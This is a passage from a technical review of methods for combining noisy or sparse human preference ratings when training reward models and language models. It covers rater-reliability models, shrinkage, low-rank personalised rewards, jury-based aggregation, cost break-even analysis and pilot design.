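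Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with three training losses, two base models and two datasets, and it raised the length-controlled win rate in all 12 combinations. The median gain was about 2.4 points. The three largest gains, of 7 to 12 points, all came with SimPO, which was unstable on one of the datasets, HelpSteer2. There, SimPO alone cut Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding RGPO brought it back to only 25.6%. Training on HelpSteer2 also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate with every loss, with or without RGPO. Some of the gains therefore mean only that RGPO made training less harmful.

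Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts, also scored by an AI judge.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a plain vote | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Low-confidence ratings removed | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Item weights only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
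| Dawid-Skene labels only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from the Dawid-Skene labels, but these also changed which items the model trained on. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. The smaller training set explains why training took 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as a benefit of better-quality signals. The gain could come from dropping contested items rather than from knowing which raters to trust. The comparison with confidence filtering doesn't rule this out, because that filter removed only 4% of the ratings. A better control would drop the 29% of items with the most evenly split votes, regardless of who cast them.

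The HelpSteer2 results are another reason to doubt that rater identities matter much here. That dataset has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each rating's position in the list instead, as if one person had given every first rating, another every second, and so on. With DPO, RGPO gained an average of 2.6 points using these stand-ins and 1.9 points using the real identifiers in MultiPref. Huang and colleagues point out that the positions differ in average scores and estimated reliability, so they may carry some information. But if each position mixes ratings from many people, the method can't be learning much about individuals.

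All the runs used one random seed. As Huang and colleagues made the weights depend less sharply on agreement, the length-controlled win rate fell steadily from 38.3 at the default setting to 36.4, then jumped to 39.1 at the flattest setting. Differences of one or two points are probably within the noise.

### Filtering users by how often they choose the better model

Chatbot users are a cheap source of preference labels, but nobody checks whether they read the responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's response more often than users who click at random. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among fully attentive users, then

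P(user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + attentiveness × (μ − ½)

This is Crowd-BT's formula with attentiveness equal to 2η − 1 and an average over prompts in place of each item's p. The method therefore doesn't need the text of the prompts or responses. It uses EM to estimate each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users.

If μ = 0.98, a user with an attentiveness of 0.98 would choose the stronger model in about 48 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 would choose it in about 30. If μ = 0.74, the numbers would be 37 and 27, which are harder to tell apart because chance typically moves them by three or four. If the models were equally good, both users would choose each model about 25 times.

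Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained Qwen2.5-7B on their labels with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original.

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
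| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter recovered more than half of the possible gain when the models differed in quality and none of it when they didn't. Since every user had 50 labels, counting how often each user chose the stronger model would have produced the same ranking as estimated attentiveness and selected the same people. EM is useful when users have given different numbers of labels, or when the developer wants to keep everyone above a certain level of attentiveness instead of a fixed percentage of users.

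To do that, the developer also needs to know μ. Cai and Li point out that fully attentive users with μ = 0.6 produce the same data as users with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ = 1. They suggest estimating μ by having experts label a few dozen comparisons, or setting a plausible upper limit on it.

The simulated users all had the same underlying preferences, but real users might reasonably prefer the weaker model, perhaps because its answers are shorter. The filter would remove these users as inattentive while keeping users who always pick the longer answer without reading it. Cai and Li also assume that everyone asks similar kinds of questions. If the stronger model is much better at coding but no better at writing, people who mainly ask for help with writing will look careless. The developer could estimate μ separately for each topic, but would then have fewer labels per user for each estimate.

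### Errors that depend on the item

Some items are harder to judge than others, whoever rates them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models this with flipping-aware DPO, which gives each item a probability ε that its label is the reverse of the true preference. A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the difference between the scores the model gives them. Training alternates between the regression and the language model and uses no rater identifiers.

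Flipping-aware DPO uses the same formula for the observed label as RE-PO, with η = 1 − ε, and when RE-PO is used with DPO, the two methods make identical updates to the language model whenever those values match. They differ only in the error rate, which RE-PO sets for each rater across all items and flipping-aware DPO sets for each item across all raters. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof also relies on an accurate language model.

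Flipping-aware DPO showed large gains on simulated errors. When the researchers reversed 40% of the training labels, Llama-3.1-8B trained with ordinary DPO picked the preferred response in 65.0% of clean test pairs, and the best competing method reached 66.6%. Flipping-aware DPO reached 78.9%, about the same as with 20% of labels reversed. But the simulated errors came from a logistic model with the same kinds of features as the method uses, and the researchers reversed a label whenever its error probability exceeded 0.8. Such a sharp rule is much easier to learn than human mistakes would be. The researchers gave the method only the length features in these tests so that it would have incomplete information about the errors, but length was also part of the rule.

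With no added errors, the results were mixed. On the UltraFeedback data, the test accuracy of Pythia-1B, a small model, rose from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate over the starting model stayed at about 67%. So it is unclear how much the method would help with ordinary human ratings.

The choice between the two kinds of error rate depends partly on how the developer assigns the work. Suppose two equally skilled raters each mislabel 40% of long technical items and 10% of short ones. If one rater gets only the technical items and the other only the short ones, RE-PO would tend to estimate their reliabilities at about 0.6 and 0.9. Specialists could therefore lose influence because they take the hardest work. Assigning items at random would give both raters the same mix but waste the specialists' knowledge. Flipping-aware DPO has the opposite weakness, because it treats labels on similar items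 as equally reliable even if one rater clicks at random and another reads carefully.

An error rate could depend on both the rater and the item. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes a step towards this by modelling what raters know and how well they can judge a response, then adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how closely their feedback should match their true preferences. In a setting where raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. But estimating a separate error rate for every combination of rater and kind of item would require many more labels from each rater.

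## Working with raters who each see only part of the data

Unlike the panel in the survey experiment, raters in preference projects rarely see every item, because nobody has time to read tens of thousands of responses, and people join and leave during the project. MultiPref's 227 raters gave 184 ratings each on average, which covers less than 2% of the items. If the organisers had divided the work evenly and at random, two raters would have about three items in common. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so two people hardly ever rated the same response.

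Sparse ratings make it harder to learn about individual raters because each person supplies little evidence, and the evidence from different people is hard to compare. A rater who gives low scores may be harsh, or may have received a poor batch of responses.

### What twenty ratings reveal about a rater

The easiest case is a rater whose items all have known correct answers. If the rater's true reliability is p, the share they get right after n ratings has a standard error of

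√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.09 after 20 ratings and 0.02 after 400.

Twenty ratings are not enough to distinguish a rater with accuracy 0.8 from one with accuracy 0.7. The better rater gets 16 right on average and the worse one 14, but chance typically moves each count by about two. The worse rater does at least as well as the better one about 29% of the time. The developer would need about 150 ratings from each rater for the 0.1 gap to be twice its standard error.

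Estimates of a rater's reliability have larger errors when the correct answers are unknown. Suppose the developer can only compare a rater with a colleague whose reliability is known to be 0.8. A rater with a reliability of 0.8 agrees with this colleague on 68% of items and a rater at 0.7 on 62%, so the developer has to detect a gap of 6 percentage points instead of 10. After 20 shared items, the standard error of the estimated reliability is 0.17, almost twice as large as with known answers. Methods like RE-PO don't need shared items because they compare raters with a model, but their error is still at least as large as with known answers, and the model's own errors can add to it.

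### Flags and shrinkage

If only a few ratings are missing, the developer can still use a network that combines ratings from a fixed panel. The network needs an input for each missing rating, but a 0 alone would be indistinguishable from a tie. The developer therefore gives the network two inputs per rater: the rating, or 0 if it is missing, and a flag that is 1 if the rating is present and 0 if it is missing. During training, the developer can hide some ratings at random so that the network learns to handle many different patterns of missing ratings.

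This works for a panel of ten with one or two people absent. With 200 raters and five ratings per item, the network would have 400 inputs and almost no examples of any particular five people rating together. The network can also learn misleading patterns from the flags. If a specialist rates only the hard items, the network may learn that the specialist's absence means the item is easy. That pattern no longer holds if the developer assigns the work differently.

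Shrinkage is a remedy for noisy estimates at any level of sparsity. It pulls each rater's estimate towards the group mean, and pulls hardest on the raters with the fewest ratings:

estimate = (number right + k × group mean) / (n + k)

Here k is the variance of a single rating around the rater's own reliability, divided by the variance of true reliability between raters. If true reliabilities have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, k is 0.185 / 0.0025 = 74, so the group mean counts as much as 74 ratings. A rater who gets 19 out of 20 right has a raw score of 0.95 but an estimate of (19 + 55.5) / 94 = 0.79. A rater who gets 380 out of 400 right has the same raw score but an estimate of 0.92.

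The difference matters when the developer turns reliabilities into voting weights. With the weight log(p / (1 − p)), the first rater's raw score of 0.95 gives 2.94, and an average rater's 0.75 gives 1.10. The first rater could then outvote two average colleagues based on only 20 ratings. Shrinkage lowers the first rater's weight to 1.34, which is less than the two colleagues' combined 2.20.

The developer can estimate the spread between raters from the same data. In this example, raw scores based on 20 ratings would have a variance of about 0.0118, of which 0.0093 is sampling noise. Subtracting the noise leaves the 0.0025 that reflects real differences between raters. Because noise makes up nearly 80% of the apparent variation, a developer who skips this step would mostly be rewarding raters' chance results.

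Shrinkage towards a single mean works badly if the raters fall into distinct types. If most people are at 0.85 and a few click at random, the mean describes neither group, and shrinkage makes the random clickers look better than they are. Shrinking each rater towards the mean of their own type would work better.

### Grouping raters who judge alike

Raters can be grouped by their preferences as well as by their reliability. The developer chooses the number of groups, K, and gives each group its own reward model. Training alternates between two steps.

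1. Assign each rater to the group whose model makes that rater's ratings most probable.
2. Refit each group's model to the ratings of its current members.

The aim is to make this total as large as possible:

sum over raters of the highest value, among the K groups, of log P(rater's ratings | group's model)

Nobody has to decide in advance which groups matter, unlike in NUTMEG, which takes each rater's group as an input. The number of groups trades bias against variance. Adding groups makes the members of each group more alike, so its model can describe them more closely, but it leaves each model fewer ratings to learn from.

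Suppose 200 raters each compare 20 pairs of equally good responses, and their rates of choosing the shorter response are spread evenly from 20% to 80%. The developer estimates each rater's rate as their group's average. The table shows the mean squared error of these estimates if every rater is in the right group.

| Groups | Error from differences within groups | Error from sampling noise | Total |
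|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0300 | 0.0001 | 0.0301 |
| 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0001 | 0.0076 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0009 |
| 200 (one per rater) | 0.0000 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |

No developer could achieve the ten-group result, although it is far better than the alternatives. Each group would be 6 percentage points wide, but 20 ratings estimate a rater's rate only to within about 10 points, so many raters would end up in the wrong group. Two groups are more realistic, but shrinking each rater's own rate towards the overall mean gives an error of about 0.0081 without any groups, which is nearly as good as two groups with perfect assignment.

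Grouping raters helps more when group membership predicts many preferences at once. If a rater's opinions about tone show which group they belong to, the other members' ratings can help predict that rater's opinions about safety, even if that rater has never rated safety.

### Describing raters by a few learned features

Raters don't always fall into groups, and one rater may agree with a second about tone and a third about length. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would allow for this but needs far too much data. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. A typical model with 7 billion parameters uses 4,096 of these numbers, so twenty yes-or-no ratings are too few to determine their weights.

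Low-rank reward models reduce the number of weights per rater to a handful. The idea comes from recommender systems. Imagine a table with a row for each rater and a column for each response, in which almost every cell is blank. If people's tastes are mixtures of a few common ones, a small number of filled cells is enough to estimate the rest. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this to language models by learning B reward functions that all raters share, plus B weights for each rater:

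reward for rater i = w₁R₁(response) + w₂R₂(response) + … + w_B R_B(response)

Suppose one shared function measures detail and another measures brevity. Response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on brevity, and response B scores 1 and 3. For a rater with weights of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on brevity, the rewards are 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is 0.65. For a rater with weights of 0.5 each, the rewards are 1 and 2, and the probability is 0.27. In practice, the developer doesn't choose what the functions measure, and they may not match any quality that people have a name for.

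With 200 raters and eight shared functions, each a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, the model has about 34,000 weights, compared with 819,000 for separate models. Every rating improves the shared functions, but a rater's own weights improve only with that rater's ratings. Under standard assumptions, the error in those weights is proportional to √(B / n), where B is the number of shared functions and n is the number of ratings from that rater. Using eight shared functions instead of two therefore doubles this part of the error.

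#### How many raters, and how many ratings from each

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose much the same model and analyse how to collect data for it. They bound the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population. For m raters who give n ratings each, the main term in the bound grows with the square root of

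(W/n + D) / m

where W is how much the loss varies between one rater's ratings, on average, and D is how much the average loss varies between raters. With a fixed number of raters, D/m remains even if each of them gives unlimited ratings. With a fixed budget of mn ratings, the expression becomes (W + nD) / mn, which is smallest when n = 1. This is the same algebra that favours one rating per item when new items are free.

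Suppose W = 0.2 and D = 0.02, and the developer buys 10,000 ratings. The expression is 2.7 times as large for 500 people giving 20 ratings each as it is for 10,000 people giving one each, and 19 times as large for 50 people giving 200 each. But the developer can learn almost nothing about a person's weights from one rating. The bound treats every rating as training data for a model that can already tell people apart, so it doesn't show how many ratings are needed to tell them apart. On a fixed budget, using more raters to represent a population leaves fewer ratings from each rater to learn about that person.

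The experiments on low-rank models vary widely in size.

| Study and data | Raters used in training | Ratings from each | Ratings to fit a new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, simulated raters | 1,000 | 45 | 9 |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 | 100 or 150 | 50 |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 | about 4 | about 4 |
| Barreto and colleagues, simulated raters | varied | varied | 10 to 30 |

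Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten ratings from a new rater, their model correctly predicted that rater's other choices about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in the training data. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in the prompt, did no better than chance, possibly because few people judge text by features like adverb count, so a language model is unlikely to infer such preferences.

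In another comparison, more useful to a developer, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's ratings without rater identities, and refitted only its last layer to each new rater. This gave no improvement over the unadapted model. Apparently, the internal features of a reward model trained on pooled ratings had lost much of what distinguished the raters. They also show that when raters agree, a model that doesn't use rater identities is often better, because it has less to learn.

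#### Tests on real preference data

Using real people's ratings from PRISM, about four per person, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model shared by everyone. These figures are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, could not reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and LoRe's creators told them that a bug in the released data preparation had affected the numbers. On corrected data from another collection, Community Alignment, LoRe scored 99.5% on its training pairs but about 61% on new ones, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model it started from.

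Eldagla and colleagues built a version that is less prone to memorising. It splits each rater's weights into two parts,

rater's weights = population weights + rater's deviation

and penalises large deviations, which is shrinkage applied to preferences instead of reliabilities. It beat the pretrained reward model by three points on Community Alignment. To find out how much of this came from knowing the raters, Eldagla and colleagues set every deviation to zero after training. Accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, well within the noise. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

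Lack of data does not seem to explain the result on Community Alignment, where the 200 raters had a median of 225 pairs each. Personal deviations didn't help even for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs. Removing the penalty didn't help either, so shrinkage had not simply suppressed real differences. For 60 new raters, adding a personal deviation based on five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and with up to 50 pairs it was never more accurate than the population weights alone.

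The method can find individual differences when they are large. With 60 simulated raters who had clearly different tastes, a rater's own fitted preferences predicted 91% of their choices, while a single set of preferences for everyone predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues also altered the PRISM data so that two groups of raters wanted opposite things, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. These artificial differences were much larger than most real ones would be, so the tests don't rule out weaker individual preferences.

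The model may also have missed differences between raters because its features did not capture them. Eldagla and colleagues kept the internal features of a pretrained reward model fixed, and Barreto and colleagues' experiment suggests that such features can lack the information needed to tell raters apart. The planted differences on PRISM avoided this problem because the researchers inserted them directly into those features. Learning new features together with the rater weights would be a fairer test, but it would need more data and computing power. For now, these results are the best evidence here on real raters, and they suggest that a developer with sparse ratings should expect little from modelling individual preferences. They are weaker evidence about detecting careless raters, which the researchers did not test separately.

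### From predicted ratings back to one label

The most ambitious remedy is to predict all the missing ratings. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, train a model that predicts how each individual labeler in a dataset would judge a given item. The developer then decides on the composition of a jury by allocating seats to people with particular characteristics. For each new item, the system

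1. draws labelers from the dataset to fill the seats,
2. predicts each juror's decision and averages the predictions,
3. repeats this for many randomly drawn juries, and
4. reports the median of the juries' averages.

Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from having much effect on the result.

How many seats each group gets can decide which response is preferred. Suppose the model predicts that members of one group would choose response A with probability 0.8 and members of another with probability 0.3.

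| Seats for the first group | Seats for the second group | Preference signal for A |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.40 |

If the target is the population share, the seats should match the groups' shares of the population. If the developer wants some people to have more say, such as those a harmful answer would affect most, the allocation of seats makes that decision explicit. Ordinary training also gives some people more say, but without anyone noticing. If ten people give 500 ratings each and a hundred people give 50 each, the ten supply half the data. Eldagla and colleagues' method weights people by how many ratings they give, whereas LoRe divides each person's loss by their number of ratings so that everyone counts equally.

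Giving a group more seats on the jury doesn't add evidence about its members' opinions. If the dataset contains ten people from a group, a jury with forty seats for that group repeats the same ten opinions, along with any errors the model makes in predicting them.

#### Averaging probabilities, rewards or votes

The developer also has to choose what to average. Suppose a low-rank model predicts reward differences between A and B of +6, −1 and −1 for three raters. Their probabilities of choosing A are then 0.998, 0.27 and 0.27.

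| What the developer averages | Preference signal for A |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.51 |
| Rewards, then converts the average to a probability | 0.79 |
| Each rater's more likely choice | 0.33 |

Averaging the probabilities is the right way to estimate the population share. Averaging the rewards gives more influence to the rater with the strongest predicted preference, which makes sense only if one person's reward of 6 means the same as another's. Counting each rater's more likely choice discards the uncertainty in the predictions. If the model has little information about individuals and predicts 0.7 for everyone, counting choices gives a signal of 1, even though its predictions imply that 30% of people disagree.

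Some rules are designed to protect whoever likes a response least. One rule gives each response the lowest probability any rater assigns to it, then rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Suppose nine raters put 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, while a tenth puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. The lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, so the signal for A is 0.33. If the tenth rater exaggerates and reports 0.87 and 0.13, the signal rises to 0.6, which is what that rater wanted. With plain averaging, the same exaggeration would move the signal only from 0.24 to 0.27.

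### A shared block of items, then separate blocks

A developer can avoid some of these problems by planning the collection in advance. Everyone first rates the same small block of items, then a separate block that nobody else rates. The shared block lets the developer compare raters, and the separate blocks cover as many items as possible.

Eldagla and colleagues give a good reason for having raters judge some of the same items. They considered writing different responses for each of their simulated raters, but a model could then have predicted every choice by recognising which rater a response was written for, without learning how the raters' preferences differed. They therefore had all the raters judge the same pool. Human raters who write their own prompts create a similar problem, because a difference between two people's ratings may come from their prompts rather than their preferences.

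Suppose 50 raters give 200 ratings each. The table shows how the size of the shared block affects the rest of the budget. The last column gives the standard error for a rater with a reliability of 0.8, treating the other 49 raters' verdict as correct.

| Shared items | Ratings spent on them | Separate items | Standard error of a rater's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.09 |
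| 40 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.04 |

A shared block of forty items seems a reasonable compromise. It is too small to rank the raters precisely, but it can expose people who click at random, and after shrinkage it gives usable starting values for a method that also learns from the separate blocks. It uses a fifth of the budget. If the same 10,000 ratings were assigned at random to about 8,000 items, with no shared block, two raters would have only about five items in common.

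The shared items should cover the same range of subjects as the rest of the work and include both clear and close cases. If they are all easy, nearly everyone will get them right and the careful raters won't stand out. The developer should mix them unlabelled among the other items so that raters don't take special care over them. Spreading some of them over the whole project also helps show whether a rater has become harsher or more careless. Raters who join later can rate the same shared items.

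The separate blocks should be random samples of the remaining items. If some items need a specialist, the developer can assign those items randomly among the specialists, so that no rater looks unreliable just for getting the hardest items.

The design doesn't suit a crowd of 1,000 people who give ten ratings each. A shared block of five items would take up half the budget and still leave a standard error of 0.18 for each person's reliability. A crowd that large represents a population much better than 50 people would, so the developer could use nearly all the ratings on separate items and fit one reward model for everyone.

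## Testing whether learned aggregation repays its cost

A developer who trains an aggregator pays for reference ratings at the start and then saves a few ratings on every item. These savings can recover the initial cost if the project is large enough, the aggregator keeps working, and better labels lead to better models.

### The break-even point

Averaging with K raters on each of N items takes NK ratings. Suppose a learned aggregator gives equally accurate signals with K′ raters, once R reference raters have labelled M of the items for training. It takes NK′ + MR ratings, so it saves ratings only if

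N > MR / (K − K′)

Kagrecha and colleagues give an example with 10,000 items. Averaging uses 20 raters per item, or 200,000 ratings. The network needs 14 raters per item, or 140,000 ratings, plus 20,000 from 20 reference raters who each label 1,000 items. The total is 160,000 ratings, 20% fewer than averaging. At this rate, the network starts to save ratings at 3,334 items. If it saved only one rater per item, the project would need more than 20,000 items to save any ratings.

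The measured saving of 29% would leave 14.2 raters, which the example rounds down to 14, in the network's favour. With 15 raters, the total is 170,000, the saving is 15%, and the project needs more than 4,000 items.

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same budget. Plain averaging could use the 160,000 ratings to get 16 raters per item, so the network's advantage is the difference between averaging 16 ratings and averaging 20. If 70% of the population prefers response A, the typical error in the estimated share is 0.115 with 16 raters and 0.102 with 20. The improvement is small, and a reward model trained on 10,000 items would smooth out much of the error in either case. If new prompts are nearly free, the developer could also spend the money on more items with fewer ratings each, which may help the reward model more.

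### Why the saving may vanish with small panels

The reference panel needs the same number of ratings however few raters the project uses, but smaller project panels save fewer ratings per item. The table applies the 29% saving to smaller panels, rounds up to whole raters, and keeps the reference panel at 20,000 ratings.

| Raters per item with averaging | After a 29% saving | Whole raters needed | Items needed to save ratings |
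|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.2 | 15 | more than 4,000 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 8 | more than 10,000 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 4 | more than 20,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3 | no saving |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | no saving |

A developer could avoid the rounding by buying two ratings for most items and three for the rest. Using an average of 2.13 raters per item instead of three would reduce the total number of ratings for datasets of more than about 23,000 items, but the network would then have to work with some ratings missing.

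The 29% may not hold for small panels either. Much of what a network can learn is how raters relate to each other, such as which of them make the same mistakes. With a single rating, the network can only correct for that person's habits. It also can't reduce the number of ratings below one, so at most it could produce a better label for the same money.

### Engineering time and changing raters

Ratings are not the only cost. If building and maintaining the aggregator costs E dollars and each rating costs q dollars, the rule becomes

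N > (MR + E/q) / (K − K′)

For such small networks, the main cost is an engineer's time rather than computing. In the table, engineering costs $10,000, there are 14 raters instead of 20, and the other numbers come from the example. The prices of $0.10 and $0.70 are the ends of the range Liu and colleagues estimated for annotated pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2. At $12 an hour, $3 pays for 15 minutes of work.

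| Price per rating | Engineering cost, in ratings | Break-even number of items |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| $0.70 | 14,300 | about 5,700 |
| $3.00 | 3,300 | about 3,900 |

Learned aggregation is therefore easier to justify when each judgment is slow and expensive, but projects that collect such judgments are also the least likely to have 14 people rate every item.

Even short judgments take each rater a long time at this scale. If a comparison takes 79 seconds, as it did for text in the study by Broukhim and colleagues, each of the 14 raters would need about 220 hours for 10,000 items. Kagrecha and colleagues acknowledge that this would be tedious and suggest splitting the items among more people. One way is to hire several panels and train a network for each. The panels can share the same reference ratings, but each has to rate the 1,000 training items itself, so every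 extra panel adds 14,000 ratings.

| Panels of 14 | Total ratings | Saving compared with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160,000 | 20% |
| 2 | 174,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 188,000 | 6% |
| 4 | 202,000 | −1% |

With four panels each person still rates 3,250 items, or about 71 hours of work, and the saving has gone.

Learned aggregation also requires extra ratings when a rater is replaced or the items change, while averaging does not. If each new rater has to rate all 1,000 training items, 40 replacements use up the 40,000 ratings saved by using the network. Changing the items takes more ratings than replacing a rater. A project that moves from general conversation to coding may need reference ratings on 1,000 coding items, and two such changes would also use up the saving.

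### Running a pilot

Since the saving depends so much on the project, a developer should measure it before committing most of the budget.

1. Recruit raters in the way the full project would, and split them at random into an input panel, a reference panel for training and a separate reference panel for testing.
2. Split the items into training, tuning and test sets. The input panel rates everything, the training panel rates the training and tuning items, and the test panel rates only the test items.
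3. Choose the settings of every method on the tuning items, allowing each method the same number of attempts.
4. Run each method with different numbers of input raters and measure its error against the test panel.
5. Plot error against the cost per item at the planned size of the project. For averaging the cost is K. For the network it is K′ + MR/N, which is 14 + 2 = 16 in the example.
6. Train reward models on the signals from the best few methods, at equal total cost, and compare how well they predict the test panel's choices.

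The separate test panel keeps the network from scoring well just because it learned the training panel's peculiarities. The cost formula matters because a pilot has few items. Charging all the reference ratings to the pilot would make the network look far too expensive, and leaving them out would make it look better than it is.

Tuning both methods equally is difficult. In the survey experiment, regularised averaging had one setting, which Kagrecha and colleagues chose separately for each panel size. The network had six, including its learning rate and layer sizes, which they adjusted step by step but kept the same for all panel sizes. It is unclear which method this favoured. Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. When Cao and colleagues changed one setting of RE-PO, more than half of its largest gain disappeared.

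#### Simple rivals to include

Regularised averaging is the obvious baseline, and another is to remove the noisiest raters and average the rest. Kagrecha and colleagues kept even their least consistent rater and did not test averaging without such raters. The developer should identify noisy raters by how consistently they rate repeated items, not by how often they disagree with the majority. Even this filter can remove real opinions, so the developer should leave the test panel unfiltered when the target is the population share.

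A third baseline corrects for each rater's average harshness, which requires far less training data than a network. If it does nearly as well as the network, the developer can do without most of the reference ratings.

The last option is to spend the money on more items. Extra items don't make the label on any one item more accurate, but they help a reward model predict preferences on new prompts. The developer can therefore judge this option only at step 6, and a pilot that measures only label accuracy will always undervalue it.

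### How large the test has to be

Ratings from one person are not independent pieces of evidence. If a test rater happens to share the outlook of the training panel, the network will look good on every item that person rates. Suppose K test raters all rate the same N items, and the developer averages the difference in error between two methods. The variance of that average is

item variance / N + rater variance / K + remaining variance / (NK)

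Adding items does not reduce the middle term. For example, if the standard deviations are 0.05 between items, 0.02 between raters and 0.2 for everything else, 6,000 test ratings give a standard error of 0.006 when 20 people all rate the same 300 items, and 0.009 when five people all rate the same 1,200.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used real ratings to measure how much this matters. They repeatedly drew items and raters from existing datasets and simulated two AI models. The first gave answers with the same distribution as people's, and the second was the same except that they changed 30% of its answers at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the first model was better.

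They did this once with new raters drawn for each item, as if nobody rated more than one, and once keeping track of who rated what. The table covers DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, and a toxicity dataset in which the same group of people rated all 20 comments in a batch. "Distribution" means comparing the models by the share of people who gave each answer, and "majority" means comparing only the most common answer.

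| Dataset and measure | Ratings needed, raters not tracked | Best number per item | Ratings needed, raters tracked | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, distribution | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 100 |
| DICES, majority | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Toxicity, distribution | 500 | 9 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Toxicity, majority | 500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1 |

When the measure was the distribution, which better suits a developer estimating the population share, tracking raters raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For the majority answer on the toxicity data, one rating per item remained best, but the test needed five times as many ratings in total.

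These numbers are rough. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few budgets, such as 500, 1,000 and 2,500, and at most 100 ratings per item. The toxicity data also has few raters per comment, so drawing 20 of them means counting the same people several times. A budget of 1,000 ratings at 100 per item covers ten items, too few to represent the range of prompts in a real project.

The more serious difficulty is that two good aggregation methods will differ by much less than a 30% change in the answers. When Pandita and colleagues changed only 20%, with raters tracked, the distribution test on DICES needed 2,500 ratings instead of 1,000, and the majority test did not reach significance even with 50,000. The increase from 1,000 to 2,500 roughly fits the usual rule that halving a difference quadruples the ratings needed to detect it. By that rule, detecting a difference equivalent to changing 5%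 of the answers would need about 36,000 ratings, nearly as many as the network saves in the example.

A test with 20 people and 300 items is a reasonable compromise. With a standard error of 0.006, it would often miss a difference below about 0.012. If the test shows no difference, the developer should choose averaging because it is simpler to run.

With 1,000 training items and 14 input raters, this pilot needs 44,200 ratings. A developer who goes on to use the network would need all but the test panel's 6,000 anyway. If the developer decides to average instead, the 1,300 pilot items will have 34 ratings each instead of 20, so the pilot will have used 18,200 more ratings than necessary.

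### Whether better labels make better models

Everything up to step 5 measures labels. The survey result carries over to language models only if equally accurate signals lead to equally good models. Kagrecha and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity, and that researchers studying how to combine labels often make a similar assumption without stating it. Experiments with deliberately corrupted preference labels give some idea of how safe the assumption is.

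#### How much wrong labels hurt

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model with DPO on summaries and dialogue. They used a larger reward model to label which response was better, corrupted a chosen share of its labels, and evaluated the results with the same reward model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the one it started from more than half the time.

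So modestly better labels probably produce a modestly better model. If an aggregator cut wrong labels from 15% to 12%, these results suggest the model would gain less than three points. Detecting a three-point advantage in direct comparisons takes about 1,100 independent judgments if the advantage must be twice the standard error.

The damage also depends on the model and the task. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compared reward models trained with different shares of the labels flipped at random. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that response with the language model's ordinary output. The table shows how often the picked response won.

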